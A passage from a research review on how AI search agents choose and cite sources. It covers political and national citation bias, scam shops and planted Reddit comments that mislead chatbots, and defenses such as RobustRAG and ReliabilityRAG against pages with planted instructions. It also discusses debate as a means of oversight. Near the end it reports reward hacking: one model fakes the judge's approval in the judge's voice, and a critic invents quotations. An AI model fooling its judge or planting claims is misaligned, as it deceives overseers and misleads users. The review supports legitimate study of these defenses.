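For Claude, Grok and Perplexity, the researchers counted every page the search returned, whether or not the model cited it, so these models' shortfall of 9 to 12 points seems to arise before they choose what to cite. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers could see only the cited pages, and its shortfall was the smallest.

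The choice of search engine can matter more than the choice between a search engine and a model. In Peru, the share of domestic news differed by more than 20 percentage points between Google and the other search engines. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning news sources than Google.

Models themselves also favor some languages and countries. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gave models contradictory information in different languages, and the models tended to favor the Chinese version and disfavor the Russian one. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested models with questions in languages other than English. On questions about states and countries, 41% of the answers were centered on the United States, against an expected 10%. Ceron and colleagues also found a US-centered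 default in *WILDSEEK*.

Seo and colleagues proposed an experiment that varies the model and the search system separately, which could show how much each contributes. The companies' records would also help. According to Kerche and colleagues, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026. The designation requires OpenAI to assess the risks in how it selects sources, and lets approved researchers request data.

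### Searching in more than one language

Google's AI summaries cite far more local sites when the question is in the local language. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected the summaries that Google shows above its search results for health questions. When they switched the questions from English to the national language, local sites' share of citations rose from 16.6% to 57.5% in Japan and from 2.7% to 36.4% in South Korea. They identified local sites by country endings such as .jp, so they may have missed local sites that end in .com. The figures don't show whether the health advice improved.

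A search agent could switch languages without being asked, but current models often choose the wrong ones. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions that each need evidence from at least two languages. To answer one of them, a model must identify a town from a church named only in French sources and a person named only in Serbian ones. Of the ten models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 69.7% of its answers correct, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst, with 33.8%.

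About two-thirds of the classifiable errors occurred before the agent had searched in every language it needed. Only 6% came from staying in the language of the question or falling back on English. More often, the agent tried the wrong language or only some of the right ones.

Agents also have more trouble using evidence when it is spread across several languages. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) kept the questions of an English test but spread the evidence over 12 languages. Agents found less of the evidence, cited it less reliably and were less well calibrated. *MARS* (2026) trains agents to decide when to switch languages and reports more reliable searching as the number of languages grows. Its goal is to find the evidence, which does not guarantee that the cited pages come from a fair mix of countries.

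### A curated collection or the open web?

Another way to control the sources is to choose them in advance. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. Iceland had scheduled a referendum for August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining.

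Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once using the open web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs rated the answers and flagged unsuitable sources.

| | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52% | 67% |
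| Publishable with minor edits, counting only answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

In 87% of the cases where the curated system failed to answer the question, it returned a statement that the collection lacked the information. When it did answer, reviewers more often considered the result publishable.

The last row is an unfair comparison because reviewers could flag curated articles only as outdated, but could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged about 10% of the 1,088 web citations they saw. Few answers had a second reviewer, so most flags reflect the judgment of only one of the five reviewers.

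Reviewers rated web answers with flagged sources about as clear and relevant to the question as the others, so checking only the text of an answer would miss much of the problem with weak sources.

The researchers also used a national survey to find out who reads each news outlet the system cited. Of 153 references to outlets in the survey, 87 (57%) went to outlets whose audiences lean right. Some of those audiences are only slightly right of centre, but the tilt remains when their outlets are excluded. Four outlets with strongly right-leaning audiences received 63 references, while two with clearly left-leaning audiences received 33. None of the system's 287 web answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

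Both patterns disappeared when the researchers reran the same questions with the same model and nearly the same prompt, but asked for the citations as a structured list. In the rerun, RÚV received 50 citations, and the cited outlets' audiences matched the population politically. The researchers also followed redirecting links to their destinations this time, so some of the difference may come from how they counted. Either way, the 57% describes one configuration of the service, not Gemini in general.

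The rerun also tested adding a list of recommended sites to the prompt. The list raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. It did not increase citations to RÚV, which was not on the list.

### What each study counts as political bias

For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", to four search engines from five countries before the 2024 European Parliament elections. They also questioned ChatGPT, which had no web access, and Microsoft's Copilot, which did. They then counted how often the results mentioned each party or politician.

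Google mentioned the radical right far more than any of the three benchmarks would predict. The radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its previous election result and 17 above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls and past results would suggest, but not more than the media did, so whether ChatGPT was biased depends on the benchmark.

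The researchers did not record whether a mention was favorable, so an article warning about a far-right party counts the same as one praising it. Because a left-leaning newspaper may publish many such warnings, a system can mention the right too often and still cite mostly left-leaning sources.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, rated each cited news outlet by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter. Of the news citations from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models, 15–26% went to left-leaning outlets, about 1% or less to right-leaning ones, and nearly all the rest to outlets in the centre.

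In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries, mostly based on topics trending in the United States, to Google, Bing and six AI search engines. They used ratings from the firm Media Bias/Fact Check to measure the political leaning of the sources each engine returned. The sources from all eight leaned left on average, so the AI engines were not clearly more neutral than Google and Bing.

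Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI engines spread their citations more evenly over websites, which seems to contradict the Latin American study. Zhang's team included every kind of website, while Kerche and colleagues counted only news. Zhang's team also measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a system cites every site on its list equally often and approaches 1 when a few sites get nearly all the citations.

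The Gini index can make a narrow system look diverse. A system that cites ten sites ten times each has a Gini index of 0, but its effective number of outlets is only about 10. One that cites 50 sites 19 times each and 50 more once each scores worse on the Gini index, at 0.45, although its effective number is over 50. Similarly, in Yang's data, Perplexity's models cited more news outlets than Google's (1,430 against 881) but had a higher Gini index. The AI engines in the larger study gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, against 10.3 for conventional search, so their lower Gini scores may not mean that users see more varied sources.

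### Four standards, four verdicts

These studies disagree partly because they hold sources to different standards. The 153 Icelandic news references show how much the choice matters.

| Cited sources should match | Verdict on the Icelandic references |
|---|---|
| The population's politics | Too many outlets with right-leaning audiences |
| Expert judgment | Too many opinion pieces and partisan outlets |
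| What people read most | RÚV is missing |
| The evidence | The outlets' names can't settle it; each claim needs checking |

Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster opposed to EU membership, and Viðskiptablaðið, a business newspaper, have equally right-leaning audiences. A population standard treats them alike, but reviewers flagged Útvarp Saga 12 times and did not flag Viðskiptablaðið at all.

Fixing other problems with the references may or may not correct their political skew. The survey scores each outlet's audience from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). The population scores near 0, and the references averaged +0.17. Removing three often-flagged outlets, Útvarp Saga, Nútíminn and Fréttin.is, would satisfy the experts and also bring the average to about −0.04, close to the population's. Adding 50 references to RÚV instead would leave it at about +0.10.

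Even when the population is the standard, the result can depend on which political scale is used. The same references leaned right but matched the population on a second scale, from nationalist to internationalist, which Einarsson and colleagues consider more relevant to a vote on the EU.

For factual questions, the evidence is the best standard. If a third of the public believes a false claim, that doesn't mean a third of the cited sources should support it. But evidence alone can't decide whether Iceland should join the EU, because people also disagree about how much sovereignty or trade matters. An answer to that kind of question has to represent people's opinions, but it is unclear in what proportion. *WARP* (2026) aims to match the opinions of a population, but it also includes a rival test of fairness that rewards rare views even when they get more space than their share of the population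 justifies.

### Who should choose the sources?

Developers already make many of these choices. Nakano and colleagues wrote detailed rules on reliable sources for WebGPT's labelers. The main objection is that a company can favor its own business without outsiders being able to tell. Zha and Chang found that Google's health summaries in the United States cited YouTube, which Google owns, more than any other site, and that several of Baidu's most-cited sites were its own. YouTube also hosts videos from major hospitals, so the pattern doesn't prove self-interest.

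Public bodies are more accountable to voters, but they would be judging the press that is supposed to scrutinize them. Evrópuvefur is editorially independent, but the foreign ministry funds it, and the government proposed the referendum that Evrópuvefur was explaining. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers might seem pro-EU.

A rating firm's questionable judgment can spread to every system that uses its scores. Zhang and colleagues converted Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility ratings to a scale from −10 to 10, on which Wikipedia got −0.9. Wikipedia made up 41% of Gemini's rated citations, which helped put Gemini last for credibility. Someone who trusts Wikipedia more would rank Gemini higher.

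**Readers** could choose for themselves which sites an agent may use. This imposes nobody else's list, but people could exclude every source that might correct them. They may also pay little attention to sources. In 1,534 comparisons where users picked the better of two AI answers that both cited news, Yang found no significant link between their choices and the politics or quality of the outlets. (They may not have opened the links.)

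An independent body that publishes its ratings but can't block any source would avoid some of these problems. Einarsson and colleagues suggest this kind of labeling but did not test it.

### Quotas and other remedies

A quota sets how many sources from each side reach the model. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a quota on 210 controversial questions after adding accurate but one-sided documents to the collection being searched. A small model labeled each retrieved document, and the system gave the answering model two in favor, two against and one neutral, with an instruction to avoid bias.

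Each answer scored +1 if it was in favor, −1 if against and 0 if neutral. The method moved the average score closer to 0 by 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the number of added documents and the side they supported. An average of 0 can still hide one-sided answers, since 100 in favor and 100 against cancel out. A quota also can't help when the search finds only one side, and it would create a false balance on a question that the evidence has settled.

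Other methods seek variety without fixed numbers. *DIVERGE* (2026) searches separately for each viewpoint. It found that just prompting for diversity made answers worse without making them much more varied. *PRISM* (2025), which reorders news articles by political leaning, found a trade-off between political variety and relevance.

The evidence on local search indexes is less direct. Zha and Chang's comparison of Google and Baidu comes close, but the two search engines differ in ownership, language and censorship as well as in their indexes. Baidu's summaries also cited fewer sources than Google's.

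Einarsson and colleagues propose adding the curated articles to the web system's recommended sources. Another option is to search the curated articles first and use the web only when they don't contain an answer. On the 179 questions that reviewers rated in both versions, the web system answered 82 that the curated one did not, so falling back to the web would fill many gaps. The remaining answers would come from articles that experts had already approved, though someone would have to keep them up to date.

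## Pages written to mislead, and pages written by AI

Some web pages are made to deceive the people who find them. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that sells brands protection against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Across all three, they appeared in about 9% of the 6,795 answers.

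Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% gave the link without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned shoppers in 24% of its risky answers. If each chatbot supplied a third of the answers, the other two together warned shoppers in only about 3% of their risky answers.

Podqi benefits commercially if the problem looks large, and it defined "risky" broadly. The term covers shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses, which are harmless until a scammer buys them. The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. Podqi wrote the questions, so the test can't show how many real shoppers followed such links or lost money.

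The chatbots did worst on questions about international shipping and regional websites, where 16% of answers contained a risky site. Sometimes they invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones.

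Some models are much harder to fool than others. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models went shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, but Claude Opus never did.

### Planted claims and thin coverage

A chatbot may repeat a false claim because someone planted it where search agents would find it, or because hardly anyone else has written about the subject, a gap researchers call a data void. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) raises both possibilities for news and politics, where the worry is propaganda.

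*A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* (Caswell, 2026) describes Cornell research in which very short planted comments changed what AI search tools recommended. Recommendations were easiest to manipulate for the queries people are most likely to ask. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (Smirnov, 2026) reports that even the wording of a search snippet can affect which results small GPT models choose.

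Other tests show how little it takes to mislead a model when no other pages cover the subject. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater. ConsumerAffairs reports that the marketing agency Fractl invented a company and that models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs.

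But a model can also answer that it found nothing. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the marketing software company Ahrefs asked chatbots questions about Xarumei, a brand it had made up, including some about products and events that didn't exist. Two versions of ChatGPT handled 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi.

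The two explanations often apply together. Android Authority reports that after the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped trading independently, scammers built copies of its website, and some cloned shops appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. The scammers filled the gap the retailer left, and researchers suspect that the scammers also planted pages to influence the models.

The best remedy depends on which explanation matters more. A search company can block a network that plants claims, but blocking it won't supply the missing reliable pages. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could collect false news claims already circulating and count the planted pages and reliable pages that discuss each one. If chatbots repeated heavily planted claims even when reliable coverage was plentiful, thin coverage could not be the whole explanation.

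### How many cited pages did AI write?

Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them and ran that text through Pangram, a commercial program trained to tell AI-generated text from human writing.

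Pangram labeled about 16% of the distinct pages as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. Copilot had the highest rate, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low because it is the 765 flagged pages divided by all 10,453 pages that ChatGPT cited, including those Pangram did not analyze.

The detector also makes mistakes, which affect the 16% as follows:

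flagged share = true share × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Pangram raised no false alarms on 200 human texts and caught all 200 texts that the researchers generated for the test. But it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed AI-written pages at the same rate in the audit and raised no false alarms, the true share of AI-written pages would be 0.16 / 0.686, or about 23%.

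The detector could also have overcounted. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of correctly classifying all 200 human texts. At that rate, if it missed no AI text, the true share would be about 15%. The range could be wider, because the human test texts all dated from before 2022, and many people now use AI to edit what they write. Nobody confirmed that all 105 articles were AI-written either.

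An AI-written page isn't necessarily a bad source, and the audit didn't check the pages for accuracy. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers. Blocking a few content farms wouldn't remove many of the others, because they were spread over 1,754 domains, two-thirds of which had only one flagged page.

### When models cite what models wrote

Citing AI-written pages could create a feedback loop. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that the appeal deadline in Eastmere is 21 days, and a website publishes that answer as an article. A search agent finds the article and cites it, and a second website bases a new article on the agent's answer. The web now has two pages giving the wrong deadline, both derived from the chatbot's original answer. Because a model rewrote the claim each time, a program that looks for copied wording may not connect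 them.

The audit contains direct evidence of one step, in which chatbots cite another AI system's research. The cited domains included factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", and Pangram flagged 28 of its pages.

The audit measured the share of AI-written sources only once, so it doesn't show that the share is growing. It also doesn't show that errors travel around the whole loop. To trace the loop, researchers could save false statements from chatbot answers, look for new pages that repeat them, and check whether later answers cite those pages. The statements would need to be distinctive enough that two writers are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently.

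### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads ten pages together, a single malicious page can change how it treats the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defense called RobustRAG that prevents this. In its simplest form, the model answers the question once for each page, seeing only that page, and the most common answer wins, so a malicious page controls only one vote.

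This makes it possible to prove that an answer is safe from a limited attack. Suppose the leading answer has a votes and the next has b. If someone changes k pages, the leader loses at most k votes and the rival gains at most k, so the new lead is at least

(a − k) − (b + k) = a − b − 2k

If the original lead was more than 2k votes, this is above zero and the winner stays the same, whatever the changed pages contain.

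Suppose that of ten pages about Eastmere, seven give 30 days, two give 21 and one doesn't answer, so 30 days leads by five votes. Changing two pages can narrow the vote to five against four, but 30 days still wins. Changing three can make 21 days win by five votes to four, so the guarantee covers two changed pages but not three.

An attacker who can only add pages has less power. A new page can't change an existing page's vote, but it can still push the lowest-ranked page out of the top ten. Xiang and colleagues therefore ignore the k lowest-ranked pages and count votes among the rest, where a lead of more than k is enough.

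The defense fails when enough pages copy the same outdated source. Suppose the ten pages are instead the old newspaper article, six motoring sites that copied it, the town's own page, a resident's blog post and one page with no answer. The count is then seven votes for 21 days and two for 30. The wrong answer leads by five, so the same proof guarantees that it survives changes to any two pages. The proof assumes a limit on how many pages an attacker controls, but here a single outdated article accounts for all seven wrong votes.

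Giving each group of copies one vote would improve accuracy but guarantee little. If the blogger learned the deadline independently, 30 days would win two votes to one, and changing a single page could reverse the result. If the blogger took it from the town's page, the vote would be tied.

### What the protection costs

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions, but models can phrase the same answer in many ways. "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as one answer. RobustRAG has two methods for this:

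- **Keywords.** A program extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the pages again.
- **Word by word.** The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from each page separately, and the program adds up the probabilities. One page can add at most 1 to any word's total. For long answers, if no word has a clear lead, the model picks the next word without using any page.

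Xiang and colleagues tested the defense on the top ten passages from Google Search. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the keyword method answered 71% of questions about recent news correctly, compared with 69% without a defense. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever one added page contained. Under two actual attacks, the undefended model's accuracy fell to 5% and 16%, while the keyword method still answered 72% correctly.

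The defense made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. It also worked less well for short biographies, which a judge model scored out of 100. With Llama 2 7B, the average score was 71.8 without a defense and 62.2 to 70.6 with one, depending on the method. The guaranteed scores were only about 39 to 46.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that loses less detail. It also answers from each page separately, but then uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the main model reads those pages together. If two groups are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked pages.

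The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten pages. In the attacks, one of those pages contained planted instructions. The news column gives the percentage of correct answers, and the biography column gives scores out of 100. Each cell lists the result with no attack, then with the malicious page ranked first, then with it ranked tenth.

| Method | Recent news questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
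| No defense | 77, 49, 64 | 81.0, 65.6, 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71, 68, 70 | 61.2, 60.4, 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76, 70, 76 | 80.1, 77.9, 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost about one point when there was no attack, while RobustRAG lost 20 on biographies. But ReliabilityRAG has a weaker guarantee. It guarantees only that the chance of keeping a malicious page becomes very small as the number of pages grows, provided that at most a fifth are malicious and the second model rarely misjudges contradictions. That model scored about 91% on ordinary test sentences but 70% on deliberately difficult ones, and a careful attacker would write the difficult kind.

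Copies are still a problem. In the Eastmere example, the seven pages that say 21 days agree with each other, so they form the largest group. ReliabilityRAG would discard the town's page, and the main model would write its answer without seeing it. A high search rank wouldn't help, because this version uses rank only to break ties.

A second version of ReliabilityRAG, for larger numbers of pages, gives rank more influence by sampling high-ranked pages more often. Shen and colleagues argue that a high rank is hard to fake because search engines have been improving their defenses against manipulation for two decades. Xiang and colleagues did not rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. The shopping test suggests caution about relying on rank for small brands and regional shops, although it did not record where the risky sites ranked.

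### Live search and longer answers

These tests only partly resemble live search. RobustRAG's passages came from a real search engine, but the researchers in both studies planted the malicious pages themselves. The long answers were biographies of a few sentences or paragraphs, much shorter than a research report with dozens of citations.

Both systems also retrieve pages only once. With a search agent, one malicious page in the first round could lead to several more in the second, so the number of malicious pages might exceed the limit that the guarantee assumes. Some questions also need facts from two pages, so no single page can produce the answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts and protecting each part separately, but did not test this.

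Voting helps least in the cases where the shopping test found the most problems. Xiang and colleagues note that a reliable answer is possible only if useful pages outnumber malicious ones. If a small brand has no regional shop, a search for one may return mostly fake shops, and a vote will pick a fake unless the model can answer that no such shop exists.

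## Debate as a check on one-sided evidence

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG can only choose among the pages that a search returned. Debate gives a second model a reason to look for evidence the first one left out. The two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. OpenAI suggested it for web answers in 2021, because a model rewarded for convincing references can learn to cherry-pick them.

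A model might read ten pages about a herbal supplement and quote only the two that report a benefit. A rival model trained to win the debate would quote some of the other eight. If the first model can predict this, it does better by giving a fair answer from the start. Training through debate could therefore improve the model's answers even when no rival is present, so the system would not have to run a debate for every user.

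Debate could also help a judge with questions too big to check in full. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. It has to say how many are in each half of the range, and its rival picks a half where the count is wrong. After about ten such steps, only one number is left, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Debaters might similarly narrow a dispute about a long research report to one sentence and the page it cites.

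Debaters can show the judge part of a web page, but Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if they can't fake that part. In their small experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. They could choose the pixels but not alter them. With six pixels, the competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The equivalent for web pages would be exact quotations that a program has checked against the page.

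### The judge has to favor the truth

Debate rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. Whether this holds depends on the judge. If the winner earns 1, the loser earns 0 and the judge picks the true side with probability a, then arguing for the truth earns a on average and arguing for the falsehood earns 1 − a. The advantage of the truth is

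a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

A judge who is right 70% of the time gives the truth an advantage of 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). Occasional random mistakes reduce this advantage, so training takes longer. But if a judge is right only 45% of the time on some type of question, the advantage is −0.1, and training on those questions rewards the falsehood.

In the Eastmere example, a debater arguing for the old 21-day limit could quote the newspaper article and six motoring sites that copied it. Its rival could quote the town's page and show that the six sites copied the article. A judge who counts links might still choose 21 days. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that misleading arguments can let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. For harder questions, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) raises another possible obstacle, the obfuscated argument, which is false but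 too complicated for the other side to refute.

### People corrected more mistakes than they made

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people on ten technical topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Each participant first chose between two opposing general statements, such as that a reliable supersonic aircraft had or had never been developed. This split participants into two roughly equal groups, based on whether their general belief was right or wrong.

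Participants then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the government funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one for each statement, argued in three rounds of up to 100 words each, and participants chose again. In the comparison group, a single copy argued for one statement, the false one in about half of the sessions, and participants could ask it questions.

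The main debate test had 92 participants, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who heard a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Single adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were about three times as likely to change their minds as people who had been right. A single adviser changed minds about as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

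This is good evidence that the debates carried useful information, but 57.6% is still low for a choice between two statements and, with 92 people, isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing. People who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so the false side still won most of their debates. If a trainer used their verdicts as rewards, the true side would have an advantage of about −0.11, compared with about +0.40 for people who began with the right belief.

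Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other people about a different question on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, and the researchers suggest in their introduction and conclusion that the benefit carried over. The result doesn't establish this, because the p-value is 1.0. It is so high partly because they corrected for running many tests, but without that correction it would be about 0.14, which is still weak evidence. They also note that final accuracy was almost the same as in the main test, but the uncertainty on that difference runs from −15 to +13 percentage points.

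### Voting after a debate

The highest human accuracy, 65.3%, came from votes weighted by confidence. Rather than run a separate voting experiment, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their answers afterwards. An ordinary majority vote reached 62.5%, so only two more groups were correct with weighting.

Most of the gain is what one would expect from averaging out individual mistakes. If each of three people is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

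3p² − 2p³

Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, people were right about 58.6% of the time after the debate, which gives 63%.

Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of the group shares. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members started with the right general belief, but 44% of the time when most started with the wrong one, no better than single participants with that belief in the main test. Accuracy also didn't improve when people discussed the debate in small groups, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

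### Model judges gave mixed results

The paper's title suggests that debate doesn't help weaker models, but the results vary from model to model. These are the accuracies of six models that judged the debates without any instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
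| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Five of the six models ended up far more accurate than the human participants, probably because their training data already contained many of the answers. Debate therefore had less room to improve their accuracy than it would have on questions about recent events.

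To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues told the models what to believe, and half of the time the belief was false. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the other three commercial models changed little. A model that kept its false belief may have been following instructions, because the researchers told it to answer from the assigned viewpoint, though also to revise that view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons.

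Panels of models had trouble too. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who disagreed with the majority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, such judges gave up right answers 19% of the time and wrong answers 26% of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the debate, so a jury of models probably shouldn't consist of copies of one model.

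### How often is the single adviser right?

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a similar comparison with claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of their 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with an adviser.

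The comparison is slightly biased toward debate. The researchers picked the 51 debate judges from the adviser group for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, and these judges had already practiced on the adviser sessions. Their starting accuracy was similar, though, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A bigger issue is that the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Combining the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report shows that people ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If people responded to other advisers in the same way, and an adviser was right with probability c, their accuracy would be about

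0.37 + 0.47c

An adviser that was right 70% of the time would leave people about as accurate as the debates did. Many search agents do better than that on everyday questions, so a reader might gain little from debate on those questions. The case for debate is stronger on disputed questions. It is also stronger in training, where a model rewarded for persuading people would not necessarily stay right 70% of the time.

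Debate also made participants' confidence more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after a single adviser (lower is better). Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so participants who heard a single adviser did worse than if they had given that answer every time.

Model judges did well in this study. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people, and 78.5% when both it and the debaters had a participant's background and beliefs. One possible reason for the contrast with Carro and colleagues' results is that these debaters had outside sources to cite, so a judge could learn something new from a debate.

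### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a fairer adviser, a model that solved a programming or logic problem and defended its own answer rather than a side the researchers had assigned. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones.

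| Debater and judge | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not significant. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated the critic. Five pairs are too few to be sure this pattern holds generally.

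Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters in training because accepting a wrong answer rewards it. Rebuttals added no measurable improvement, so one round of criticism may be enough for a judge that can check the work.

### Training a model by debate

The studies discussed so far used debate to help a judge but did not train the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution, and another criticized it. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. For example, if six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answers.

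Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by writing comments in the judge's voice, as if the judge had already approved the solution. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability matters more because a trainer can't tell when to stop training on questions without known answers.

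The critic also learned to fool the judge. With no length limit, it soon won almost every time because the judge favored long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. It attacked correct solutions even when told to confirm them, since it got no reward for agreeing. The paper also describes a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training again raised accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

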